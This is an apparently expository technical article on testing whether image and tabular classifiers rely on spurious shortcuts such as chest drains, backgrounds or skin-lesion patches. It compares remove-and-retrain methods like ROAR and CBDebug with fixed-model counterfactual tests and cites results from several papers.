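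Even an imperfect proxy can largely replace a deleted variable when a model is retrained. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) gives an example in which the outcome is Y = ZW plus noise, where Z and W are independent standard normal variables and a proxy Q has a correlation of ρ with Z. If an analyst deletes Z and refits, the best available model uses ρQ in its place, and the average squared error rises by 1 − ρ², which is 1 when ρ = 0, 0.19 when ρ = 0.9 and 0.02 when ρ = 0.99. Shuffling Z in a fixed model that computes ZW raises the average squared error by 2, whatever ρ is. As the proxy improves, retraining without Z therefore adds almost no error, even though the fixed model relies on Z as much as before.

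One response is to delete several related features at once. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes software for measuring feature importance, calls this leave-one-group-out. Deleting D and P together would force the new model to use L, but the developers would have to know that the clip belonged in the group.

### Two ways to draw the wrong conclusion

The D-only model used only the drain, but its score does not change after removal and retraining, so a developer might wrongly conclude that it never used the drain. The score stays the same because the drain is redundant with other features, which the retrained model can use instead.

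The opposite error is to see a change and infer reliance when there was none. Suppose the first model uses only L. Its score may still differ from the retrained model's for several reasons:

- The removal may also delete useful information, through the collateral damage of a projection or because painting over a drain covers part of the lung's edge.
- The removal may add information. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the shape of the blanked area can itself reveal the class. A grey strip where a drain used to be is as good a cue as the drain.
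- The second model may have had more training, a possibility that the baseline in the Reveal2Revise experiments ruled out.
- Training starts from random weights and processes the images in random order, so two runs on identical data can end with different models.

In the example with the clip, chance alone could produce a large change. Suppose the first model happened to settle on L and the retrained one on P. At a hospital where drains and clips are unrelated to the disease but the lung sign works as before, the first model's accuracy would be 90% and the retrained model's 50%. The developers might well conclude that the drain had been valuable, although the first model had ignored it.

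Another piece of evidence for the usual conclusion was that the gain was largest for patients with a collapsed lung and no drain. The first model's poor score on these patients suggests that it relied on the drain, but the developers had that score before they retrained anything. The retrained model's better score shows that these patients' images contained enough information for a better diagnosis. Developers could also repeat the retraining from many random starts and compare it with a sham removal, in which they remove an unrelated concept of similar size and retrain in the same way. If the gain persisted across the random starts and did not appear after the sham removal, they could conclude that access to the drain tends to harm this training procedure. That would make it more likely that the first model had relied on the drain, but they would still need to test the first model itself.

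### Refitting only the last layer

The first model affects the new score more if the developers refit only its last layer, because the score then depends on what the first model's internal representation encodes.

Suppose the first model relies on the drain, and its earlier layers also encode the lung sign, but its last layer ignores that sign. After the developers delete the drain, a refitted last layer can use the lung sign and score 90%. If the earlier layers never encoded the lung sign, the refitted model scores 50%, which is chance. Full retraining would give 90% in both cases, so refitting only the last layer can distinguish a model that encodes the lung sign from one that does not. It still does not measure how much the first model relied on the drain, because that was determined by the old last layer, which the developers have replaced.

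In the SHIFT experiment on biographies, the gain from switching off the gender features with the classifier's weights unchanged is evidence about the original classifier. The further gain from retraining shows what a new classifier could learn from the remaining features.

### The case for retraining

The best defence of retraining comes from research on explanation methods, which score each pixel of an image by its importance to a network's decision. A common way to check such a method is to blank out the pixels it ranks highest and measure how far the network's accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) objected in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that the network had not been trained on images with blanked pixels, so its accuracy might fall because the images differed from its training data rather than because the pixels were important.

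Their alternative, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), replaces the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, then trains a new network from random weights. They trained five networks for each condition because separate runs give slightly different results.

Results on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, support their objection. A standard network scored 76.68% on intact images. When the researchers blanked 90% of the pixels at random without retraining the network, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A network trained on images with 90% of the pixels blanked scored 63.53%. The remaining pixels held enough information for a fairly good classifier, so lost information cannot explain most of the drop to 0.5%.

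The team also built a small artificial dataset where the informative features were known. Each case had 16 features, generated by

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

The label was positive when z was above zero. Only the first four entries of a were non-zero, so only four features depended on z. The term dη added noise shared across the features, and ε added a little more. The researchers fitted a linear model and then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 were gone and the informative features began to be removed.

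Hooker's team took this as a success for ROAR, and it is one if the aim is to find out which features contain information about the label. But the fixed model's fall in accuracy also correctly showed that the original model relied on the 12 other features. Because the noise is shared, the best linear model gives weight to those features in order to estimate the noise and subtract it, so removing them brings the noise back. A retrained model could cancel the noise using the remaining four.

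Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one that produced the importance scores, and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of a feature has been removed. To detect redundancy, they remove increasing shares of the pixels and look for a sudden drop in accuracy. When an algorithm uses only some of its inputs, they recommend masking the ignored ones before retraining, because the new model might otherwise start to use them.

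Their reasoning is strongest when accuracy falls. They then consider it very likely that the removed inputs were informative to the original model. This inference is sound if the retrained model is about as good as any model could be without those inputs, and if the removal deleted nothing else. For example, if the original model beats every possible model without the drain, it must have used the drain. In a typical repair, however, the developers report that the score stayed the same or improved, so the inference doesn't apply.

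Strange inputs are also a concern with tabular data. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019; Giles Hooker, not the Sara Hooker who led the work on ROAR) give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men, about whom the model has learned nothing. In their simulations, shuffling made random forests and neural networks appear to depend more on two inputs that had a correlation of 0.9 with each other than on three others with the same true effect on the outcome. The remedies they recommend include removing a feature and refitting the model.

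Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, accept the criticism but offer a remedy that doesn't require retraining. They keep the trained model fixed and restrict the shuffling so that each new value remains plausible given the case's other values. For images, the need to retrain can depend on the type of network. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) compared ordinary networks with ones trained on images that had half their patches missing. The extra training mattered for a convolutional network, the older kind of image network. It was unnecessary for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches and can leave some out, so researchers can test the actual model.

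### Problems with remove-and-retrain

In ROAR, several popular explanation methods surprisingly did no better than choosing pixels at random, and some did worse. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, reproduced this result and argued that it was partly caused by the benchmark itself. ROAR is based on the assumption that deleting the pixels important to a model will leave little information about the label. But a trained model need not use every informative feature, and the retrained model can learn the unused ones, which remain in the images.

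They also identified a less obvious problem, which they call the sign issue. Suppose a network treats stripes as evidence for "zebra" and against "tiger". An explanation method gives stripes a high score in pictures of zebras and a negative score in pictures of tigers. ROAR deletes the highest-scoring pixels first, so it removes the stripes from the zebras but not from the tigers. In the new dataset, stripes identify tigers perfectly, which makes them more informative than before. The retrained model therefore scores well even though the explanation was correct.

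Cai and colleagues proposed keeping the top-ranked pixels instead of deleting them, and adjusting the existing network instead of training a new one. In the version that needs the least computation, they refit only the last layer, using 10% of the training images. This is about 100 times faster than full retraining and keeps the test closer to the network under study, because the earlier layers cannot learn features they previously ignored. Under the new tests, a method called Integrated Gradients did best on all three of their small image collections, as they had expected from theory. This agreement is limited evidence for the tests, since the expectation could be wrong. On a large transformer, Integrated Gradients did about as badly as random choice.

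A retrained model's score can also depend on the shape of what was removed. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of blanking half of each image in a set of bird photographs, neither of which used a trained model. The retrained network scored 71% when they blanked scattered pixels but 28% when they blanked one solid rectangle, probably because nearby pixels can stand in for scattered missing ones.

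Song and colleagues improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons by blurring the maps of pixel importance. Blurring makes the deleted areas more compact but cannot add any information about the network. They also proved that a better result is possible with no information about the model. In their proof, the label equals one feature and a second feature is a coin toss. A procedure that always deletes the first feature gets the best possible ROAR result, because the retrained model can only guess.

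The same applies to removing concepts. If one team erases a drain with a tight mask and another covers it with a wide rectangle, their retrained models may score quite differently, even if both started with the same classifier.

### Hiding the lungs and the optic disc

*Mask of Truth* used both kinds of test on the same medical images. The researchers made five versions of a set of 93,203 chest X-rays: the full images, two versions with the lungs blacked out, and two with everything except the lungs blacked out. In each pair, one mask followed the outline of the lungs and the other was a rectangle around them, which hides their shape as well. The researchers trained separate networks on each version and tested them on all five.

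Networks trained and tested on images without lungs had an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.74 for pneumonia, even with the whole rectangle missing. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray scored 0.72 and 0.60. The parts of the image outside the lungs therefore contained a good deal of information about the diagnosis. This is a result about the dataset, and a network trained on full images might not have used that information.

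The researchers also tested the full-image networks on the masked images with their weights unchanged. For all five conditions, they did better on images without lungs than on images with only lungs, where performance on some conditions was near or below chance. The low scores are hard to interpret because the networks had not been trained on such heavily masked images. The high scores on images without lungs are better evidence, since unfamiliar masking is unlikely to improve performance. They show that the full-image networks could classify many patients from what lay outside the lungs.

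Some of that information may be medically relevant. The heart remains visible when only the lungs are hidden, and some of the fluid in an effusion may lie outside the mask. But a radiology resident found only 2 of 35 cases of disease in the images without lungs, and one of those was an enlarged heart.

The researchers expected shortcuts to transfer poorly to another collection of X-rays, so they tested the networks on full images from one. Networks trained on images without lungs had AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.63, compared with 0.56 to 0.72 for those trained on full images. Networks trained on little besides the lungs also did poorly, at 0.51 to 0.67, so shortcuts alone cannot explain the low scores.

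For the eye images, the retrained scores at first suggested the opposite, that the networks were using the right part of the eye. The researchers used 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye and trained networks to detect glaucoma. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained without the disc scored close to chance, with AUCs of 0.58 and 0.44 for the two kinds of mask. Those trained on the disc alone reached 0.78, better than the 0.68 for full images.

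The networks trained on the optic disc alone may have been relying on its size, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma. The relevant sign is the size of the cup, a hollow in the centre of the disc, relative to the size of the disc. Without changing the networks' weights, the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in images from only one of the two groups, healthy or glaucoma. The AUC rose to 1.0, although nothing about the disease had changed. The networks were highly sensitive to the size of the visible area, which in the original images was the size of the disc.

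## What replaces a removed concept during retraining

When developers remove the concept of a chest drain from a model and resume training on the same X-rays, drains and collapsed lungs still occur together in the data. Any feature that separates X-rays with a collapsed lung from those without can lower the loss. The developers hope the model will learn to use the edge of the lung, but it may instead use a proxy for the drain, such as the clip that fastens it.

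If the earlier layers train as well, the network may rebuild the information about the drain in other units that nobody marked. The removal may also have destroyed information that the diagnosis needs, which retraining can make up for only if a substitute survives. All three can happen in one repair. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, the usual evaluations mainly confirm that a model avoids the shortcuts its developers already know about. They do not establish that it now uses features relevant to the task.

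### Retraining with CBDebug

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) introduces CBDebug, a method designed to keep a model from relearning a shortcut after an expert has deleted it. Enouen and Galhotra tested it on PIP-Net, whose concepts are image patches, and on a post-hoc concept bottleneck, whose concepts are words. The post-hoc model uses CLIP, a network already trained on captioned images, to score each picture against a long list of terms such as "beach", "forest" and "hooked beak". A final linear layer then classifies the picture from roughly 10 to 30 of those scores.

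The main datasets were Waterbirds, which combines birds with land or water backgrounds, and MetaShift, which contains cats and dogs photographed indoors or outdoors. The Waterbirds training set has 1,057 waterbirds on water but only 56 on land, and 3,498 landbirds on land but 184 on water.

Six computer-science graduate students stood in for the expert. Each reviewed both kinds of model on both datasets and marked the concepts that seemed spurious. On Waterbirds, the average agreement between two students reviewing the same model was 97.9% for PIP-Net's patches but 51.4% for the post-hoc model's words.

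CBDebug first records the original model's scores on the marked concepts for each training image. It uses these scores as labels in place of annotations that nobody collected, such as how much beach a picture contains.

The next step gives each image a weight. CBDebug copies the list of labels and concept scores and shuffles the labels in the copy, so that the marked concepts no longer predict them. It then trains a small classifier to distinguish the shuffled pairs from the real ones. If η is the probability, according to this classifier, that an image's pair came from the shuffled copy, the image's weight is:

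u = η/(1 − η)

Suppose a combination of label and background has frequency p in the real data and q in the shuffled copy. An ideal classifier gives η = q/(p + q), so the weight u is q/p. A combination that is four times as common after shuffling has η = 0.8 and a weight of 4, while one that is a quarter as common has η = 0.2 and a weight of 0.25. Multiplying each image's loss by its weight makes the data behave as if the label and the marked concepts were unrelated.

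In practice, the weights weaken the relation between bird and background but don't remove it. If the two were unrelated in Waterbirds, about 825 of the 1,113 waterbirds would be on land, so the 56 that are would each need a weight of about 14.7. For one student's choices, those 56 had an average weight of 7.1, and waterbirds on water had an average of 0.6. The weighted share of waterbirds on land rose from 5% to about 39%, but about 88% of landbirds were still on land, so the background remained a useful clue to the type of bird.

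Just before retraining, CBDebug alters some of the images. For the post-hoc model, it blends a generated picture of a marked concept into a training image at quarter strength and keeps the label. A waterbird on water might receive a faint overlay of bamboo. CBDebug is most likely to alter images with low weights, which usually fit the old correlation. For PIP-Net, it pastes in patches that show the marked concepts.

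Enouen and Galhotra then retrained all of PIP-Net, but only the final layer of the post-hoc model. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over three training runs for the original models and over the six students' sessions for the others.

| Version | Post-hoc, Waterbirds | Post-hoc, MetaShift | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
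| Original | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 84.5 ± 2.2 | 71.9 ± 2.7 | 52.4 ± 2.0 |
| Concepts removed | 13.9 ± 15.8 | 73.9 ± 15.0 | 74.4 ± 2.2 | 55.0 ± 2.6 |
| Plain retraining after removal | 33.2 ± 6.4 | 84.4 ± 2.7 | 72.5 ± 1.0 | 53.3 ± 2.1 |
| Retraining with weights only | 55.6 ± 15.2 | 87.3 ± 1.8 | 74.2 ± 4.8 | 56.1 ± 1.3 |
| CBDebug | 51.9 ± 16.2 | 89.3 ± 1.3 | 79.4 ± 4.3 | 57.3 ± 3.1 |

On Waterbirds, removal and plain retraining together improved the post-hoc model by only about 7 points. Adding the weights improved it by another 22, and also altering the images didn't help further. Most of the improvement in this column therefore came from weakening the correlation in the training data, which a developer could do without deleting any concept. Final results also varied widely between sessions, with a standard deviation of 16 points. The gains in the other three columns were between 4.8 and 7.5 points.

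### Old backgrounds under new names

The post-hoc model's most important concepts before and after the repair suggest why plain retraining achieved so little. Before the repair, the top five for "waterbird" included beach, harbour and lake, and the top five for "landbird" included forest and tree. After the removal and plain retraining, "water" had appeared in the first list and "bamboo" in the second. Students could mark only the concepts the model was already using, but the full list held about two dozen words for scenery, so many other proxies were still available to the final layer. On MetaShift, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase" among the signs of a cat, though both indicate only that the picture was taken indoors.

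With CBDebug, all of the top concepts on Waterbirds described birds, such as "duck-like body" and "hawk-like body". However, a model can still rely on a shortcut that none of its top concepts name. In a further test, GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model, replaced the students as judge. One task was to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour correlates with gender. Plain retraining and CBDebug both removed "male face" and "female face" from the top concepts. Worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 22.2% with plain retraining and to 51.3% with CBDebug. The low accuracy after plain retraining suggests that gender still affected the answers through concepts whose names do not mention it.

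The same judge also reviewed a skin-lesion model, which was evaluated on test sets that measure reliance on seven artefacts, including rulers, hair and coloured patches. CBDebug raised the AUC from 0.393 to 0.580, while plain retraining lowered it to 0.377. Even 0.580 is too close to chance to be useful in a clinic.

Enouen and Galhotra measure success by robustness. The datasets contain known shortcuts and the students were marking those same shortcuts, so a better retraining method should raise worst-group accuracy. They also write that CBDebug removes dependence on the undesired concepts, citing the lists of top concepts. Their experiments show that CBDebug usually produces a more robust model than plain retraining, but they don't prove that the original model causally relied on each concept a student deleted. With agreement of 51.4%, two students could delete quite different concepts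 from the same model.

### Shortcuts that used to cancel out

A second shortcut can also do more harm after a repair without the model learning anything new. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) criticises earlier work for assuming that a dataset contains only one shortcut, and reports that mitigating one can amplify others. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains mathematically how this happens when developers randomise some shortcuts in the training images but not others.

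In the simplest version of Alavi's model, each cue has a strength

s = ln(r/(1 − r))

where r is the share of training images in which the cue agrees with the label. The classifier adds the strengths of the cues that point to the right answer and subtracts those of the cues that point to the wrong one. It is correct if the total is above zero.

Suppose a bird's appearance agrees with its label in 85% of training images, the background in 95% and a watermark in 90%. Their strengths are 1.73, 2.94 and 2.20. For a bird with a misleading background and a helpful watermark, the total is 1.73 − 2.94 + 2.20 = 0.99, so the classifier is right. If the developers randomise the watermark and retrain, the total becomes 1.73 − 2.94 = −1.21, and the classifier is wrong. The background's weight is unchanged, but the watermark no longer offsets it.

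The same repair helps birds with both a misleading background and a misleading watermark, raising their total from −3.41 to −1.21, but they are still misclassified. In this model, randomising another shortcut can never lower worst-group accuracy, though it can lower accuracy in some other groups.

Alavi found the same pattern in a standard image network trained on a version of Waterbirds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. When training randomised only the background, accuracy on birds with a misleading watermark fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. When it randomised only the watermark, accuracy on birds with a misleading background fell from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% when training randomised only the background, to 85.8% when it randomised only the watermark, and to 98.2% when it randomised both.

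The damage can be much larger when there are more shortcuts. Alavi added eight artificial cues to photographs of cats and dogs and randomised four of them in training. Accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points on images where only the other four cues were misleading. A hospital whose patients mostly belong to such a group would be worse off after the repair, even if worst-group accuracy had improved.

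The theory assumes that the cues are independent of one another among images with the same label, which rules out close copies, such as a drain and the clip that fastens it. Removing one of two copies and retraining would normally increase the model's weight on the other, as happened with the landscapes in the post-hoc bottleneck. A real dataset can easily contain both problems.

### Information that returns in the representation

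PIP-Net's concepts could change during retraining, whereas the post-hoc model's could not because its earlier layers stayed fixed. A prototype the expert kept because it responded to a wing can gradually start responding to the surrounding water too, since the water still predicts the label. Its old example patches would then poorly represent what it responds to, so the expert would need to review the concepts again after retraining.

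This may have happened in the CBDebug experiments. On Waterbirds, PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy was 74.4% after removal alone and 72.5% after plain retraining. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the old correlations can re-enter the representation. The difference is small compared with the variation between sessions, so it is weak evidence by itself.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, studied a more extreme case by building a version of Waterbirds in which all 2,066 training birds appeared on the matching background. CBDebug's weights would help little here, since the training set has no waterbirds on land to give extra weight to.

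The team supplied the missing information separately by placing 64 birds on both kinds of background and averaging the difference between the two sets of internal representations, which gave them a direction for the background. They then trained the network with a penalty on how strongly its output responded to that direction, much like the penalty in the Reveal2Revise experiments. They tried several versions of the penalty and updated the direction regularly as the network changed. When every layer was trained and the penalty was applied at the last one, worst-group accuracy was between 93% and 97.7%, compared with 51.6% for ordinary training. Their experiments also show that removed information can reappear in another form as a network continues to train.

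The method requires pairs of images that differ only in the shortcut. Such pairs are easy to make by pasting birds onto landscapes, but two X-rays of the same chest in the same state, with and without a drain, are much harder to obtain.

### Drains, leads and borders in chest X-rays

Fel and colleagues also tested their approach on pneumothorax, using one X-ray per patient from CheXpert, a large public collection. Half of the 1,152 training X-rays showed both a pneumothorax and a drain, and the other half showed neither, so the drain predicted the label perfectly. A pretrained network with fixed weights converted each X-ray into 768 numbers, and the researchers trained only a linear classifier on those numbers.

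To identify the shortcuts, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features and selected the 120 that best separated the two diagnoses in the training images. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then scored each feature from 0 to 10 based on five X-rays with the active areas highlighted. The researchers used two sets of instructions for the scoring. In the first, they explained that every pneumothorax case in the training data had a drain and asked how specifically the feature marked a tube or line. In the second, they did not mention drains and asked whether the feature marked anything that was not itself evidence of pneumothorax. They kept 24 features using the first set and 38 using the second, with 18 in common.

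They used the kept features to rank a balanced set of 600 X-rays. Within each diagnosis, they paired the highest-ranked images with the lowest-ranked ones and took the average difference in the 768 numbers as a single direction. They added the seven directions in which the pairs varied most to form an eight-dimensional subspace. The penalty discouraged the classifier from responding to changes within this subspace.

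Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for the same classifier trained on balanced data. The penalties closed most of this gap when applied to a single direction that the researchers found using labels from an automatic drain detector. With penalties on the eight-dimensional subspaces derived from the language model's choices, worst-group accuracy matched or exceeded 56.0% in several cases.

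Matching the balanced classifier is a modest achievement here, because 56.0% is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Each test group also contained just 25 patients, so small differences between the methods mean little. The researchers still needed drain labels to balance the 600 X-rays and to choose the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set.

The researchers also can't credit the gain to drains alone. The features the language model scored as spurious included electrode leads near the shoulders, text printed on the image, side markers and black borders. Any of these might accompany pneumothorax in the training data, so a penalty that covers them could help patients without drains for reasons unrelated to the drain. The direction calculated from the drain labels lay almost entirely within each subspace, so the penalties covered the drain as well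 as seven other dimensions.

Fel and colleagues suggest that one direction was not enough either because drains differ in side, course and position, which may take several dimensions to represent, or because the language model may have found several shortcuts. Even the features chosen for tubes cannot show which explanation is right, since each pair compares two patients who differ in much besides their tubes. A sham removal that applied the same penalty to eight unrelated directions would at least show how much of the gain depends on the choice of subspace.

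### Losing useful information with the concept

Removing too much can also take away evidence that the model needs. In *Reactive Model Correction* (2024), Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues measured this loss on photographs of skin lesions, using projection to suppress three artefacts (plasters, skin markings and bright reflections) without retraining the networks. The table compares accuracy on clean images when they applied the projection to every image and when they applied it only if the artefact seemed to be present and the network had predicted a diagnosis associated with it.

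| Network | Original | Suppressed in every image | Suppressed conditionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.0% |
| VGG16 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 79.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% | 51.5% | 84.4% |

The direction for "reflection" also responded to pale skin and white patches, even in photographs with no reflection. These features may be relevant to the diagnosis, and the projection weakened them along with the artefact. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that conditional suppression can still distort useful evidence in an image that contains a reflection.

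The post-hoc bottleneck's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 25.8% to 13.9% after removal, perhaps for a similar reason. Enouen and Galhotra think the model had relied too much on the background and too little on the useful concepts, so it had little left to use once the students removed the background concepts. Removal alone slightly improved PIP-Net, which used between 100 and 200 concepts.

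A shortcut can also improve accuracy on the original data. In another of Alavi's experiments with cats and dogs, four artificial cues each agreed with the label 95% of the time, while the animal alone allowed an accuracy of only about 73%. The ordinary network scored 99.2% on images like those in the training set and 0% in its worst group. Randomising all four cues raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%, but the network lost their help on pictures where the animal was hard to recognise, so a developer who saw only the internal test score would think the repair had failed.

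Whether a network can learn a good substitute depends on which layers are retrained. In the same experiment, retraining the whole network on the edited images gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.3%, whereas retraining only the last layer gave 19.0%. Alavi concludes that the earlier layers had never learned to represent the animals. By contrast, the network used for the bird photographs had already been trained on a large general collection. Retraining only its last layer gave 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining all of it, so its earlier layers must already have encoded most of what it needed to recognise the birds.

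## Tests that keep the trained model fixed

A developer can test whether a trained classifier relies on the chest drain by keeping the classifier's weights fixed, changing the drain and checking whether the output changes. The developer can edit the image by hand, use a generative model to produce a new version of it, or alter the network's activations while it processes the image. None of these tests requires a second classifier. The main risk is that the change affects more than the drain.

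### The average effect

All of these tests can report the same quantity. Let f(x) be the classifier's score for an image x. The developer prepares matched pairs, each made of two versions of one image that differ only in the concept, and calculates:

average effect = mean of [f(x with concept) − f(x without concept)]

Suppose f is the predicted probability of pneumothorax, and the developer inserts a drain into four X-rays.

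| Patient | Score without drain | Score with drain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The average effect is (0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10)/4 = 0.30. With a threshold of 0.5, the drain also changes the classification of three of the four patients. If pasting in a same-sized patch of ordinary tissue raises the score by 0.05 on average, about 0.25 of the 0.30 comes from the drain and the rest from the pasting.

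Both images in a pair show the same patient, so other differences between patients with and without drains cannot affect the result. The calculation also needs no diagnostic labels, since it only compares the model's outputs.

An average can hide effects that cancel out. If the drain raised half the scores by 0.3 and lowered the other half by 0.3, the average effect would be zero. Researchers therefore often also report the average size of the change, ignoring its sign. Random disturbances from the editing inflate this figure, because they can't cancel out once their signs are ignored.

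A model may not rely on a cue that correlates with the labels in its training data. In MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the odds that the two sentences contradict each other are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, point out that this correlation does not show whether a model trained on MNLI relies on the word. They had a language model rewrite examples to remove a cue without changing the meaning, ran code to confirm that the cue was gone, and had another language model check the meaning. They then measured the average change in the classifier's predicted probability. BERT, an older language model, relied on nine of the ten cues, but RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same task, relied on only six. In classifiers that judge whether a review is positive, the test found no reliance on any of the cues, even though they correlated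 with the labels.

### Inserting or erasing an object

The simplest test on images, used in the 2021 skin-cancer experiment, is to paste in a real example of the object, or inpaint over one that is already there, and run the unchanged classifier on the original and edited images. The test assumes that the classifier responds to a pasted object as it would to a real one, and that nothing else in the image has changed. It mainly fails when the edit leaves an artefact, such as a hard edge around the pasted object or a blurred area where an object used to be. Researchers can check for this by making the same edit with neutral content, as the 2021 team did with skin.

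In *S²COPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026) used insertion to test a classifier before and after a repair. S²COPE trains a vision-language model without labels to describe images in short phrases, rewarding descriptions that match their own image better than other images. The team trained the model only on nature photographs and gave it no information about the calibration patches, but it described pictures from the skin-lesion archive with phrases such as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch". The skin classifier is a linear model that scores each photograph on a fixed list of such phrases.

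To repair the classifier, the team ranked groups of phrases by how well they identified a collection of benign lesions photographed with patches, and kept the best ten. They used these groups to flag 6,463 training images, deleted those images, and retrained the linear classifier. They then inserted a patch into malignant test images that each classifier had classified correctly. With the patch added, the original classifier misclassified 74.9% of its images, and the retrained one misclassified 59.9%.

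Testing both classifiers on images with inserted patches gives stronger evidence than comparing their accuracy. The 74.9% figure comes from the original classifier with its weights fixed, so it would be evidence of reliance even without any retraining. Repeating the test on the retrained classifier measures the behaviour that retraining was supposed to change. Accuracy on ordinary test images could even favour a classifier that relies on the patches, because that reliance improves the internal test score in this archive.

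The two percentages are not perfectly comparable, though, because each covers only the malignant images that its classifier recognised before the insertion, and those images may differ between the classifiers. Averaging the effect over all the malignant test images for both classifiers would avoid this problem.

The filter also changed the balance of the training data. Its precision was 95.5%, so about 6,170 of the deleted images came from the benign collection. A classifier trained on fewer benign lesions will tend to label more lesions malignant, with or without a patch, which could account for some of the 15-point improvement. A sham removal that deleted the same number of benign images without patches would measure this effect.

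Even after the repair, adding a patch made the classifier miss most of the cancers it had previously recognised. One likely reason is that the filter found only 83.4% of the patch images, which would leave roughly 1,200 in the training data. The team also kept the same list of phrases, so the linear classifier could still use those describing patches. Some of the errors may have come from the pasting itself, or from the rarity of patches in the new training data, which resembles the 2021 team's explanation for their own retrained classifier.

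### Generating a counterfactual image

Some concepts are hard to cut and paste. In a chest X-ray, a drain overlaps the ribs and the lung, and the make of the scanner affects every pixel. Researchers can instead generate a counterfactual image, a version of the same picture with one concept changed. They often use a diffusion model, which learns to produce realistic images by removing noise in small steps. They add noise to the X-ray, then let the model remove it while steering the result towards a target such as "no drain". They then run the classifier on both the original and the edited image.

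This test assumes that the generative model changes only the requested concept. But that model also learns from hospital images, in which drains and collapsed lungs occur together, so it may remove both when instructed to remove one.

In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) found that an earlier editing method could erase the drain as well when they asked it to erase a pneumothorax. Their own method uses two masks. One marks the area to edit, and the other marks an area that the method restores after every step. The rest of the image can adjust slightly, which prevents visible seams. They put the first mask over the pneumothorax and the second over the drain to produce 628 X-rays with a drain but no pneumothorax. The real test set contained only 16 such images.

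A classifier trained on the same collection correctly classified 93.3% of the real test images but only 17.9% of the edited ones. It usually still predicted a pneumothorax after the researchers had erased it. To check whether editing artefacts caused the drop, they tested a second classifier, which they had trained on different data to outline drains and collapsed lungs as well as detect the disease. Its accuracy was 93.7% on the real images and 81.7% on the edited ones, so most of the edits must have removed the visible signs of disease. This makes artefacts an unlikely explanation for the first classifier's much larger drop, but doesn't rule them out, because the two classifiers may differ in their sensitivity to the same artefact.

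The team got a similar result for COVID-19. They erased the signs of disease from 2,774 X-rays but kept the markings and other features of the hospital they came from. A classifier trained on positive and negative cases from different sources fell from 99.1% accuracy on the original test to 5.5% on the edited images. One trained on positive and negative cases from the same source scored 74.4% on the original test and 76.0% on the edited images.

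These edits remove the disease and leave the suspected shortcut. They show that the rest of the image is enough to produce a positive result, but not how much of that result is due to the drain. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) changed the shortcut instead. Their method, FastDiME, steers a diffusion model with a separate classifier that recognises the shortcut, and automatically limits the changes to a small area.

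To validate the method, they trained classifiers on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the diseased cases had the cue. The classifier trained on the strongest correlation should rely on the cue most. The table gives the average effect of the cue on the predicted probability of disease. They estimated this effect in two ways, by removing the cue from images that had it and by adding it to images that did not. The last column gives the size of the changes regardless of sign.

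| Cue and diagnosis | Diseased training cases with the cue | Effect, by removing | Effect, by adding | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 100% | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 75% | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 50% | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Drain, pneumothorax | 100% | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Drain, pneumothorax | 75% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
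| Drain, pneumothorax | 50% | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Ruler, skin cancer | 100% | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Ruler, skin cancer | 75% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Ruler, skin cancer | 50% | −0.04 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The estimated effect rises with the correlation in every case, as it should. The effect also depends on the direction of the edit. For the most biased pneumothorax classifier, adding a drain raised the score by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04. Patients with real drains may have had other features that kept the score high, or the edits may not have removed the whole drain.

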